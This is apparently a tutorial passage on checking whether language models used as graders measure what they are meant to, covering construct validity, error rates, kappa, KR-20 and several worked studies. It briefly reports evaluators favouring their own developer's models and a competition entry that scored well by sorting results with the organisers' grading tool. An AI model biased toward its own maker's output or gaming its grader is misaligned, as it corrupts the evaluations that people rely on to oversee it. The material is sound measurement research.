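# Checking whether a language model used as an evaluator measures what it is meant to measure

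## What it means to use a language model as a measuring instrument

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes text in reply to a prompt. Researchers and companies now routinely use one language model to evaluate the output of another, largely because human evaluators are slower and cost more. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that the practice has spread faster than checks on whether the scores mean what users think they mean. An evaluator model is any language model whose output is used as a measurement, whether the model acts as a grader or an answerer.

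### Graders and answerers

A grader, often called a judge in research papers, scores, labels or ranks outputs. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade short answers to science questions. Each answer came with a checklist of ten claims, and the model returned a yes or no for whether the answer made each claim. The number of yeses was the answer's mark. Zhu had written the answers claim by claim, and so knew the correct verdicts in advance. Where an answer left out a claim, Zhu often included a near-miss sentence on the same sub-topic.

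An answerer answers questions with the material in front of it, and its accuracy, rather than a verdict, becomes the material's score. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used this design in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* to study how models explain themselves. A model reads a description of a patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its prediction. A second model then sees a similar patient, who differs in at most two features, and predicts the first model's answer for that patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If the explanation raises the second model's accuracy, the explanation contains information about how the first model decides. Across 18 evaluated models, the rise was between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points.

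A language model used as a grader fails in different ways from one used to answer questions. A grader judges the material, and anyone who has the correct verdict can compare it with the grader's. An answer is either correct or incorrect, but the model may reach a correct one without using the material.

### Constructs, gold labels and two kinds of error

The construct is the property that the scores should reflect. The term comes from psychological testing, where Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) used it for an attribute, such as proneness to anxiety, that a psychologist postulates to explain how people perform on a test. Operationalising a construct means choosing a procedure that yields scores for it. Zhu's construct is coverage of the required claims, and the procedure is to count yes verdicts. Mayne and colleagues want to measure faithfulness, the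 match between an explanation and the reasoning behind the answer, and they do so by testing how much the explanation improves a predictor's accuracy. Their operationalisation is more open to doubt than Zhu's, since an explanation might help a predictor for reasons that have little to do with how the model reasoned.

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the scores as measurements of the construct for a stated use. Benchmarks, like evaluator models, can lack validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks with 29 experts and found patterns in the choice of phenomena, tasks and scoring metrics that undermine claims based on the benchmarks.

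Checking a grader requires gold labels, which are trusted verdicts that come from human experts, from a program or from the way someone built the items. These labels can still be wrong. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as "rigid", partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, and they ask why that rating should count for more than the test it is meant to validate.

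Reliability is how stable the scores are when someone repeats the measurement, or varies it in ways that should not matter. Chehbouni and colleagues tie reliability and validity to two kinds of error. Random error differs from one run to the next and lowers reliability. Systematic error pushes the scores the same way every time, which damages validity and leaves reliability untouched. An invented case shows how far apart the two can lie. Suppose a grader should rate factual accuracy from 0 to 10, and in fact awards one point for every twenty words:

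| Answer | Words | Accuracy (gold) | Score, first run | Score, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 80 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 120 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 160 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| E | 180 | 6 | 9 | 9 |

The two runs correlate perfectly, but the correlation between score and accuracy is exactly zero. The mean score and mean accuracy are both 6, so someone who compared only the averages would think the grader well calibrated. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with the example of a thermometer fixed at one reading, which no disturbance can change.

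Real graders are less extreme, but much of their error is systematic, so averaging many runs makes their scores more precise without removing the bias. Zhu's grader accepted 10.4% of the elements that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, which added almost half a mark to the average answer. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, also found that stability and correctness are separate. Between 38% and 100% of the variation across repeated runs came from the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. Lowering it to zero made the graders more consistent but barely changed how severe they were. No grader's average moved by more than nine points on a 1,000-point scale.

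Some statistics called reliability do not describe the grader. One is KR-20, a coefficient from educational testing that measures how consistently the items of a test rank the people who take it. Zhu computed a KR-20 of 0.5223 on the grader's verdicts and 0.5231 on the error-free gold verdicts. In simulations that held the grader's error rate fixed, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how widely the answers differed in quality. With one grader and one prompt, nothing about the grader varies, so the data cannot separate its contribution from that of the answers. Measuring a grader's reliability requires repeated runs or varied prompts, and measuring its accuracy requires gold labels.

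### Three accounts of validity

Psychologists have disagreed for seventy years about what makes a measurement valid. The main positions ask different things of a grader.

Cronbach and Meehl hold that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, the lawful relations that tie it to other constructs and to observable things. Suppose a test score correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. A correlation of 0.68 with an established anxiety scale favours anxiety, and negligible correlations with social class and vocational aims count against ambition. To test a grader this way, one would write down beforehand what its scores should rise with and what they should be unrelated to, then check the actual correlations, a test that the word-counting grader would fail.

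Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), treats validity as a property of how people interpret and act on a test's scores, rather than of the test itself. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, makes this more practical by setting out the chain of inferences from the observed performance to the final decision and finding evidence for each link. A grader's scores could therefore be valid for ranking answers but not for deciding which ones pass. A grader that adds half a mark to every answer still ranks the answers correctly, but if there is a pass mark in the middle of the scale, the extra half mark lets through answers that should fail. Zhu expects this of the lenient Claude grader.

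*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives a much simpler definition, under which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. By this definition, no correlation is enough to establish validity. For example, if the longer answers in a collection happen to be more accurate, a grader that counts words will agree with the experts rather well. Changing the accuracy of the answers while keeping their length constant would expose the grader, because its scores would not change.

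The sharpest dispute is over the causal account's requirement that the measured attribute exist. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, rejects that account for capabilities such as reasoning, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an inner attribute rather than just behave as if it did. Freiesleben also says Messick and Kane's approach gives little help in working out what the construct is. Borsboom objects to the network view, which identifies a construct by its relations, on the grounds that few psychological terms have relations definite enough to identify them. Freiesleben answers that the networks were thin because it is hard to test the same people on many things, whereas it is easy to run a model on extra benchmarks.

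For many graders, there is little doubt that the property being measured exists. Whether an answer contains a particular claim, for example, is a fact about the text. There is more doubt about faithfulness, which presupposes a reasoning process for the explanation to match. But someone validating a grader can use all three accounts without settling the philosophical questions, and Freiesleben notes proposals to treat them as complementary. The network view supplies predictions to test, Messick and Kane require validators to state what the scores are for, and the causal view gives a reason to change the material being graded instead of only collecting correlations.

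### The instrument is the whole configuration

The model is only one part of the instrument, although people tend to name the instrument after it, as in "scored by GPT-4.1". *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) describes a pipeline in which the score also depends on the prompt, the decoding settings (such as temperature), the parser that extracts a verdict from the model's text, and any rule for combining several verdicts. The rubric and the serving system, meaning the provider and software that run the model, are also part of the instrument. Changing any of these parts makes a new instrument, and the evidence gathered for the old one does not automatically apply to the new one.

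Some parts of the evaluator's setup affect its scores more than others. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) reports that temperature shifted one grader's alignment score by at most 0.6 percentage points, while prompt format shifted it by more than 5. The effect of format was different for another pairing of grader and evaluated model, so its size can't be assumed in advance. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) kept two models' answers to 500 prompts fixed and varied only the instructions to the grader, GPT-4.1. When the instructions asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other directions, the share of prompts with a changed outcome was 28.2 percentage points higher than in plain reruns, and the total score fell by 4.09 points. With instructions that put accuracy first, that share was 6.7 points higher than in plain reruns but the total hardly moved, so a stable total does not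 mean that the individual verdicts stayed the same.

The parser gets the least attention, although every evaluation needs a rule for replies the parser cannot read. Zhu dropped them and lost 30 of 210 answers, including every answer to two of the questions. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) assigns a random label to replies that are still unreadable after correction. In debates that Yang and colleagues ran between two graders, an unreadable first verdict counted as a vote for answer A. Some debates appeared to raise accuracy by about 0.3, but the program did not record how often this default applied, and Yang and colleagues do not attribute the gain to debate. Dropping replies can remove the hardest questions, random labels pull accuracy towards chance, and defaulting to A favours whichever answer comes first.

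How the model is served matters in a similar way. In the experiments of *Who Drifted* (2026), a provider's content filter stopped the grader from scoring a handful of items, and older scores replaced the missing ones.

Swapping the model is the most obvious change to the instrument, but it does not always have the largest effect. Yang and colleagues found no reliable difference between neighbouring releases of the MiniMax models on any of their datasets, but going from the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to the 4-billion one raised accuracy on an adversarial test from 0.463 to 0.617. When models serve as answerers, the choice of model can decide whether a study concludes that training worked. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), training a model to explain its behaviour produced explanations that helped weak answerers predict that behaviour but misled strong ones.

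### Rival explanations of a good score

A good score from a fixed configuration suggests that the material has the property in question, but the score could also have three other explanations, which the checks have to exclude.

A language model used as an evaluator may already know the answer. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of a text classifier from a description of the task and the names of the classes. With no explanation or examples, the models scored above 0.7 on several datasets. The test was balanced so that the classifier was wrong half the time, so always giving the true label would earn 0.5. To reach 0.7, a model must also match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, so its prior knowledge includes a tendency to make some of the same mistakes. A worthless explanation added to that prompt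 would have seemed to do well. Messick calls the general problem construct-irrelevant easiness, as when a pupil has already read the passage in a reading test. Cronbach and Meehl mention an even closer parallel in "empathy" tests, which scored a judge on predicting another person's questionnaire answers. The scores turned out to depend on how the judge saw people in general.

An evaluator's score can also reflect something other than the construct. Length is the standard example, but the fault can also lie in the question given to a capable grader. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) examines a study of cooperating agents that was meant to count false assertions. Its grader flagged any statement incompatible with the facts, including an agent's report that a teammate had made an error. Applying the study's scoring rule to labels from three capable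 graders reproduced the fault. Such reports were more common in one of the conditions being compared, so the fault biased the result rather than only adding noise.

Lastly, the evaluator may favour particular models. Zhu lists evaluators' preference for their own output among their documented failures. Leniency toward all models leaves a ranking intact, but an extra half point given only to models from the evaluator's own developer can reverse any comparison closer than half a point, and this bias will recur on every rerun.

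## Writing down the construct and checking that the grader is asked about it

A grader can correctly answer the question in its prompt and still produce the wrong measurement if that question differs from the one the researcher cares about. Researchers can look for this fault without gold labels by writing down a definition of the construct and comparing it carefully with the prompt.

### From a broad notion to a score

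*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a four-level scheme from political science. The top level is the background concept, which is everything people understand by a word. Researchers narrow it to a systematised concept, an explicit definition that ties the word to things an observer can detect. They then build an instrument from the definition and apply it to a set of outputs to get the scores.

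Their running example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demean", so the researcher first picks some groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. A dictionary-style definition of "demean" is still too loose to count with, so the researcher takes specific patterns from linguistic research, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. An output's score can then be the number of times these patterns occur in it, as counted by human annotators, a trained classifier or a grader.

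Each step can drop part of the construct or add something that doesn't belong to it. A list of patterns leaves out whatever its writers failed to think of, such as common slurs or calling disabled people "inspirational", two examples given by Wallach and colleagues. A loosely worded prompt leaves the criterion open to the grader's own interpretation. Adding up the counts makes five mild comparisons score worse than one vicious one. The choice of outputs also matters, because scores from one population of outputs may not carry over to another.

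Researchers often go from a broad notion to a measuring instrument without writing down a precise definition. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, gave crowdworkers only a high-level definition of a stereotype, so the workers had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation counted. A grader told only to "rate the helpfulness" also lacks a precise definition, and its scores will reflect whatever sense of "helpful" it learned in training.

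Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, propose that the definition should be precise enough for an independent researcher to apply consistently. They find it easiest to start with examples of bad outputs, then add clear good ones, then ambiguous ones with a ruling on each. They also ask whether the construct is a property of the output or of the user's experience, because users can be satisfied with incorrect answers.

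### Questions to put to a grader

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, divide construct validity into seven facets, and divide one of these, content validity, into three parts. Each facet translates into a question about a grader.

| Facet | Question |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible to someone reading them beside a sample of outputs? |
| Content: contestedness | Do people disagree about what the construct means, and does the rubric state which meaning it uses? |
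| Content: substantive | Does the rubric cover everything that belongs to the construct, and nothing else? |
| Content: structural | Does the rule for combining criteria match the way they make up the construct? |
| Convergent | Do the scores agree with another measure of the construct that someone has already validated? |
| Discriminant | Do the scores follow some other property, such as length or tone, more closely than the construct itself would? |
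| Predictive | Do the scores predict things outside the rubric that should go with the construct, such as how often users correct the model? |
| Hypothesis | Do the scores bear out what researchers already know about the construct? |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the scores, and what will developers do to raise them? |

The facets overlap, so one bad choice tends to show up in several of them. Jacobs and Wallach describe models that US healthcare providers used to select patients for extra care. The models predicted each patient's future costs, which the providers used as a measure of need. But costs also depend on access to care, and care for Black patients had cost less than care for white patients with comparable needs. In one model that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, only 18% of the selected patients were Black. A substantive check would have caught the problem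 without any data analysis, since cost depends on access to care and need does not. A discriminant check would have shown an unexpected correlation with race, and a predictive check would have shown that Black and white patients with the same predicted cost were not equally healthy.

Convergent validity, the agreement between different measures of the same construct, is the facet of validity most likely to mislead. Jacobs and Wallach warn that two scores for the risk of reoffending will probably agree if both use arrests as a stand-in for crimes. Similarly, Thomas and colleagues note that a search engine's relevance metric may agree with users' clicks only because both respond to key terms in a page's title. Two graders can also agree only because they share a prompt.

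None of these questions has a pass mark. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, and Wallach and colleagues add that high-stakes uses need stronger evidence and that every new context needs a fresh check.

### Four assumptions behind model graders

Chehbouni and colleagues reviewed commonly cited work on model graders and found four recurring assumptions. They challenge each one, with varying success.

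The first assumption is that a model can stand in for human judgment. Early studies supported it by correlating graders' scores with human scores. This is convergent evidence, so it is only as good as the human scores. Chehbouni and colleagues point to a review of twenty years of human evaluation that found inconsistent criteria and vague instructions. The grader studies also changed the question people had been asked, so their correlations compare answers to different questions. In SummEval, a benchmark of summaries, people rated fluency from 1 to 5, defined as the quality of individual sentences, while looking at five summaries together. One later study gave its grader a three-point scale and a new definition that included spelling and word choice. A second kept the original definition but labelled the bottom of the scale "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. A third gave no definition.

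Thomas and colleagues give the best reply. Crowdworkers who label search results are also guessing what somebody else wanted, and they have their own biases and shortcuts, so a disagreement between a model and a crowdworker doesn't show which of them is wrong. Finding out requires better labels, ideally from the person who made the search. In earlier work by Thomas and colleagues, a model agreed with such labels more often than third-party human assessors did. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects graders simply for differing from annotators, but it doesn't help when the only evidence for a grader is that it agrees with annotators.

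Another assumption is that language models are capable evaluators. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that graders substitute their own interpretation of a criterion for the one in the prompt, and that they mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance. In one study, simple changes to outputs led safety graders to pass up to 100% of harmful ones as harmless. Models have improved a great deal since then, and recognising a good answer may be easier than writing one, but capability alone does not show that a grader measures the intended construct. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues still found graders that were very stable under irrelevant edits (0.945) but much less responsive to edits that changed the construct (0.319).

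The third assumption, scalability, can fail when related models write the training data, supply the training signal and grade the result. Scores can then rise because the evaluated model has adapted to the grader. Thomas and colleagues describe a deliberate demonstration of this at a 2024 search competition. Two researchers who knew which grading tool the organisers were using submitted a system that sorted its results by that tool's output, and it scored well. Thomas and colleagues nevertheless oppose a ban on model graders. They argue that the same circularity would arise if one doctor sorted the documents and a similarly qualified doctor graded them, and that a ban would leave the quality of the evaluation unexamined. They instead require the evaluation to be closer to the real target than the system it evaluates, which has to be shown case by case.

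Finally, people assume that graders are cost-effective. Chehbouni and colleagues accept that graders are usually cheaper than human labour and can spare annotators from traumatic material. They object that the comparison leaves out burdens on other people, including lost income for crowdworkers, energy use and the spread of social biases. These burdens matter when deciding whether to use graders, but most of them don't affect whether a given score is accurate. Low cost can even help accuracy, because it makes repeating a measurement affordable. The re-score in the next case took 5,757 calls to graders and cost $2.71.

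### A grader that counted reports as errors

*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examines an experiment on whether errors spread between cooperating agents. A planner, a booking agent and an advisor wrote a travel plan together. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination and airport and told it to include them in every update. The advisor had weather for the wrong month, and the planner saw only part of the trip. The agents exchanged no messages in one condition, while in the broadcast condition each agent received the other two's outputs.

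The original grader, GPT-4o-mini, was given six true facts and one output, and listed the facts that the output contradicted. It was told to count any incompatible statement as a contradiction. An output's score was the share of the six facts that the grader listed, and a trial's score was the average over eight outputs. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agents, the score rose from 0.289 without messages to 0.554 with broadcasting. The experimenter concluded that broadcasting had contaminated the team with one agent's mistakes.

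However, agents that read each other's messages also discuss them. If a planner writes "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona", it has caught an error without asserting anything false, but its sentence counts as a contradiction.

For the re-score, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B labelled all six facts in each of 1,832 saved outputs. The new prompt offered four labels: the output asserts a wrong value as its own, attributes a wrong value to another source, gives only correct values, or doesn't address the fact. The majority label counted. An analysis plan, fixed before the first call, set out what each possible result would mean, and recorded a guess that an increase of 0.07 to 0.08 would remain. The guess was too high:

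| Score (Haiku agents) | No messages | Broadcast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original grader | 0.289 | 0.554 | +0.265 |
| Wrong value asserted or attributed | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 |
| Wrong value attributed only | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |
| Wrong value asserted | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |

The 95% interval for the last difference runs from −0.046 to +0.004, so there is no sign of an increase. Of the 50 outputs that planners and advisors wrote under broadcasting, 49 attributed the wrong destination to someone else and one gave the right destination.

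The second row of the table shows why better graders would not have helped. The three new graders separated assertions from reports when prompted to. When the re-score merged those two labels, which amounts to asking the original question, most of the original effect came back. The merged labels agreed well with the original grader's flags (a kappa of 0.708, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). GPT-4o-mini had mostly answered its question correctly, and a more capable model would give much the same answers to the same question.

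The damage to the comparison follows from simple arithmetic. Let M be the rate at which outputs mention wrong values, A the rate at which they assert them, and T the rate at which they only attribute them. Then M = A + T, and the difference between two conditions is

ΔM = ΔA + ΔT.

If reports of other agents' errors were equally common in both conditions, ΔT would be zero. The grader would overstate the error rate in each condition but get the difference right. But broadcasting gives agents more errors to report, so the grader makes more mistakes in the treatment condition. Running more trials would average out noise but not these mistakes. Jacobs and Wallach give a similar example from dating websites, where men exaggerate their height more often than women do, and by more. Averaging thousands of profiles would still overstate the height difference between men and women.

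The bias in this experiment was close to its maximum. Planners and advisors wrote five of the eight graded outputs, and the booking agent's error affected two of the six facts, so their reports of the error could add at most 5/8 × 2/6 = 0.208 to the score, and they added 0.204. Two other ways of communicating, in which agents exchanged only summaries, raised the attributed rate by less than 0.02. Anyone using the original score to choose between designs would have favoured teams that ignored or concealed their disagreements.

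The corrected result also has weaknesses. No human has checked the new labels yet, and agreement among three graders is evidence only of reliability. The asserted score was 0.120 higher than in teams with no planted errors, which confirms that it can rise, but 97% of that rise came from the booking agent repeating what its instructions told it to say. It remains unclear whether the graders would notice a teammate adopting the error. With Llama agents, two of 40 teammate outputs adopted the wrong destination. In 40 new trials per condition, with Claude models as graders, the asserted rate fell by 0.051 if both graders had to agree and rose by 0.016 if either was enough. Some real contamination is therefore possible, but even when either grader was enough, mentions rose by 0.154, so reports still account for most of the apparent effect.

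### Whether the verdict follows the rubric

A grader's overall verdict can depend on something other than the construct, even when the prompt describes the construct well. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) test for this in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* with a measure they call schematic adherence. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries on which a grader compares a model's answer with a baseline answer. The grader scored each comparison on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict, all on five-point scales.

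Feuer and colleagues then predicted the overall verdict from the five criteria:

overall = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + … + b₅ × style + error.

The fit gives R², the share of the variation in overall verdicts that the criteria explain. A second fit adds squares and products of the criteria, in case the grader combines them in a more complex way. The adherence score is the higher of the two R² values. The extra terms raised R² by less than four percentage points for every grader.

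| Grader | Variation in the verdict left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

All four models are well behind the current frontier, so the method is of more lasting interest than the figures.

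Feuer and colleagues treat the unexplained part as a failure to apply the rubric. That seems right if the benchmark's designers present the rubric as their definition of quality, but R² can also be low for less worrying reasons. The prompt told graders to consider how much each criterion matters in the domain. A grader following this instruction might put correctness first for a mathematics question and style first for a poem, and a regression with one set of weights for every query would leave some of that variation unexplained. Unreadable replies also became ties by default, which weakens the link between criteria and verdict. A grader may also mark down a reply for a real flaw that no criterion covers.

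Two further checks can help separate error from legitimate holistic judgment. The first is to run the same grader again. If the part of the overall score that its criteria don't explain changes, that part is random error. If it stays the same, the second check is to compare it with experts' overall verdicts. If the grader rates some answers higher than its criteria imply and experts do too, the rubric is missing a criterion, which its writers should add. If the experts don't, the grader is responding to something outside the construct.

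High adherence is not enough either, because a grader that formed one general impression and wrote it down six times would have an R² of 1. Feuer and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria, which suggests that the graders barely distinguished them. Conciseness was less correlated with the other criteria, but it had little influence on the overall verdicts.

When the benchmark converted verdicts into a ranking of models, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation. Feuer and colleagues regard this as false stability. Some of it may be harmless, because averaging over hundreds of queries cancels random error in single verdicts, though not a consistent bias. Where the rubric defines the construct, calculating the overall score from the criteria by a fixed rule is safer than asking the grader for it.

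### Writing guidance that matches the question

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asks models open-ended questions and has a grader mark the replies against written guidance. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen advise writing the question and its guidance together. If the guidance requires two items from a list of five, the question has to ask for two. If the question asks only for the name of the prime minister, the guidance should leave out the date of the election, or the grader may mark down a correct answer. Either mismatch would make the score depend on a requirement that the question didn't state.

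The institute's staff usually go through two or three rounds in which people or models answer the questions and the writers revise whatever was hard to grade. They also define partly correct answers, so that the score can show progress before a model gets everything right.

Their sample prompt shows how much of a construct the detailed instructions can define. It tells the grader that the guidance is "exhaustive" and that an answer containing none of its points is incorrect. This keeps the grader's own opinions out, but a correct answer that the writers didn't foresee will be marked incorrect. The prompt also gives refusals a separate grade, which the grader should also use when it is unclear whether an answer is a refusal. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen often report accuracy both over all questions and over those the model attempted. The first figure reflects both the model's knowledge and how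 often it attempts an answer. The second is closer to knowledge alone, though it still depends on how the grader treats reluctant answers.

### A template for the construct, use and population

Filling in a short statement like the one below before running the grader makes mismatches easier to spot, and the statement can later go into the documentation card that accompanies the results. The example shows the corrected travel-planning study. The last row should give the prompt's exact wording so that a colleague can compare it with the rows above. A new use or population needs a new statement, even if the prompt stays the same.

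| Entry | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The property, in terms that an independent reader could apply | The output states or plans on a value that conflicts with one of six facts, as its own view |
| Boundaries | Near misses and difficult cases, with a ruling on each | Reporting a teammate's wrong value does not count; planning on a wrong value counts even if the right one appears elsewhere |
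| Score | How the labels become a number | Share of the six facts asserted wrongly, averaged over eight outputs per trial |
| Use | The decision or comparison that the score supports, and any it does not | Comparing ways for agents to communicate; not judging whether the team finished its task |
| Population | The models, tasks and conditions, and how the outputs were chosen | Three-agent teams running on Claude Haiku 4.5; eight travel scenarios; outputs from steps 2 to 4 of 6 |
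| Question to the grader | The wording of the prompt | For each fact: asserted wrong, attributed to another source, asserted correct, or absent? |

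## Checking the grader against trusted labels

A grader can give wrong verdicts even when its prompt specifies the right criterion. To find out how often it does, a researcher needs a labelled sample, a set of outputs with both the grader's verdicts and gold labels.

### Drawing the sample

The safest sample is a random draw from the outputs that the grader will score in use. Annotators should label it without seeing the grader's verdicts, which could sway them. The researcher should leave out any items used to tune the prompt, or the measured error rates will be too low. A researcher who takes equal numbers of passed and failed outputs has to weight the results to match their true proportions before calculating any error rate.

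Zhu's constructed answers need no human annotators. The set has 14 answers to each of 15 questions, and each answer contains a random subset of the ten claims on its question's checklist. One answer about refrigerators incorrectly states that evaporation releases heat into the interior. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly did not count this as the checklist's claim about evaporation, but it wrongly credited the answer with mentioning an expansion valve.

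Constructing the answers removes labelling mistakes but makes the task less realistic. Zhu's answers repeat the checklist's sentences word for word, so the grader has to find a matching sentence rather than judge a fact. Zhu expects a realistic rubric to produce more errors.

### Error rates and agreement

Haiku gave readable verdicts on 180 of the 210 answers. The rates that Zhu reports for them imply roughly these counts:

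| | Grader says yes | Grader says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim present | 991 | 1 | 992 |
| Claim absent | 84 | 724 | 808 |
| Total | 1,075 | 725 | 1,800 |

Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts, here 1,715 of 1,800, or 95.3%. The false-accept rate is the share of absent claims that the grader accepts (84 of 808, or 10.4%), and the false-reject rate is the share of present claims that it rejects (1 of 992, or 0.1%). Statisticians usually report the complements of these two rates, which are sensitivity, the share of present claims accepted (0.999), and specificity, the share of absent claims rejected (0.896).

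Accuracy can be misleading when one label is much more common. If 95% of claims were present, a grader that always said yes would be 95% accurate. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that unrelated verdicts would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The gold labels are yes for 55.1% of claims and Haiku's labels are yes for 59.7%, so chance agreement is 0.551 × 0.597 + 0.449 × 0.403 = 0.510. Observed agreement is 0.953, which gives a kappa of (0.953 − 0.510) / (1 − 0.510) = 0.90. The grader that always answers yes would have a kappa of zero.

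A drawback of kappa is that it depends on how common each label is. If Haiku had the same two error rates on a set where only 5% of claims were present, its kappa would fall to 0.46, while Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) would stay at 0.895. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) recommends reporting J, sensitivity and specificity, all with confidence intervals.

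Those intervals have to allow for errors that come in groups, because all the answers to one question share a checklist and one badly worded line can cause errors in many of them. Three of the 13 questions that still had readable verdicts account for 46 of Haiku's 85 errors, and five of the 130 checklist lines account for 25. Treating the 1,800 verdicts as independent would put the overall error rate between 3.7% and 5.7%. Zhu instead drew 13 questions at random with replacement, kept every answer to each, recalculated the error rate, and repeated this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results ran from 2.6% to 6.9%, an interval about twice as wide. For the false-accept rate, the interval was 5.5% to 15.5%.

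If the scores will decide which answers pass, the researcher should also check the pass/fail decisions. With a pass mark of five claims, Haiku's decision matched the gold one for 92.8% of the 180 answers where its reply was readable. Over all 210 answers, the match rate is 85.2% if the 30 unreadable replies count as fails, and 79.5% if they all count as wrong decisions.

### Why KR-20 describes the test set

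Gold labels are expensive, which makes statistics that need none attractive. KR-20, the internal-consistency coefficient, is one of these. For a checklist of K claims,

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²),

where pⱼ is the share of answers that get a yes on claim j, and s² is the variance of the answers' total marks. If the claims were unrelated, so that an answer containing one was no more likely to contain another, s² would equal the sum above it and KR-20 would be zero. KR-20 is higher when some answers contain most of the claims and others contain few.

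In Zhu's gold verdicts, each claim is present in about 55% of the answers, so the variances of the claims sum to about 10 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 2.47. The total marks have a standard deviation of 2.16, so their variance is 4.67. The formula gives 10/9 × (1 − 2.47/4.67) = 0.52. No grader has been involved yet, so this value comes entirely from how Zhu built the answers.

Haiku's verdicts gave almost the same KR-20 as the gold verdicts, partly by luck. When Zhu added random errors to the gold verdicts at Haiku's rates, KR-20 fell to 0.470 on average, because scattered errors weaken the relation between claims. Haiku's actual errors tended to occur together in the same answers, which raised KR-20 again. With only 13 questions, the data are also compatible with a true difference of up to about 0.07 in either direction.

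Zhu's simulated test sets varied in how much the answers differed in quality. In the narrowest set, every answer had a 50% chance of containing each claim. In the widest, that chance ranged from 10% for the worst answers to 90% for the best.

| Chance of containing a claim | No grader errors | 4.72% errors (Haiku's rate) | 10% errors | 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for all answers | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
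| 40% to 60% | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 30% to 70% | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 20% to 80% | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 10% to 90% | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

A grader with a 10% error rate can get nearly the same value (0.45) as one with a 20% error rate (0.46) if the second grader's test set is wider.

To catch this kind of misreading, Zhu proposes calculating every such statistic on the gold labels too. The result, which Zhu calls the gold-computed null, is the value that an error-free grader would get on the same answers. Comparing against this value also changes how two other statistics from educational testing should be interpreted. Both resemble the probability of a correct pass-or-fail decision, and the table gives them for a pass mark of five claims.

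| Statistic | Haiku's verdicts | Gold verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Share of decisions that match gold | 0.928 | 1 |

Perfect grading scores lower than Haiku's grading on both borrowed statistics, the dependability index and Livingston–Lewis accuracy. The dependability index is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, not a probability. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten claims as a sample from a larger pool, so it counts chance variation in which claims were drawn as error, even if the grader makes no mistakes.

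Anyone with the gold labels needed for this check can also calculate the grader's error rates directly. Reporting the null next to a reliability coefficient is still useful, because it keeps readers from attributing to the grader a value that is due to the test set.

### A reliability threshold for graders

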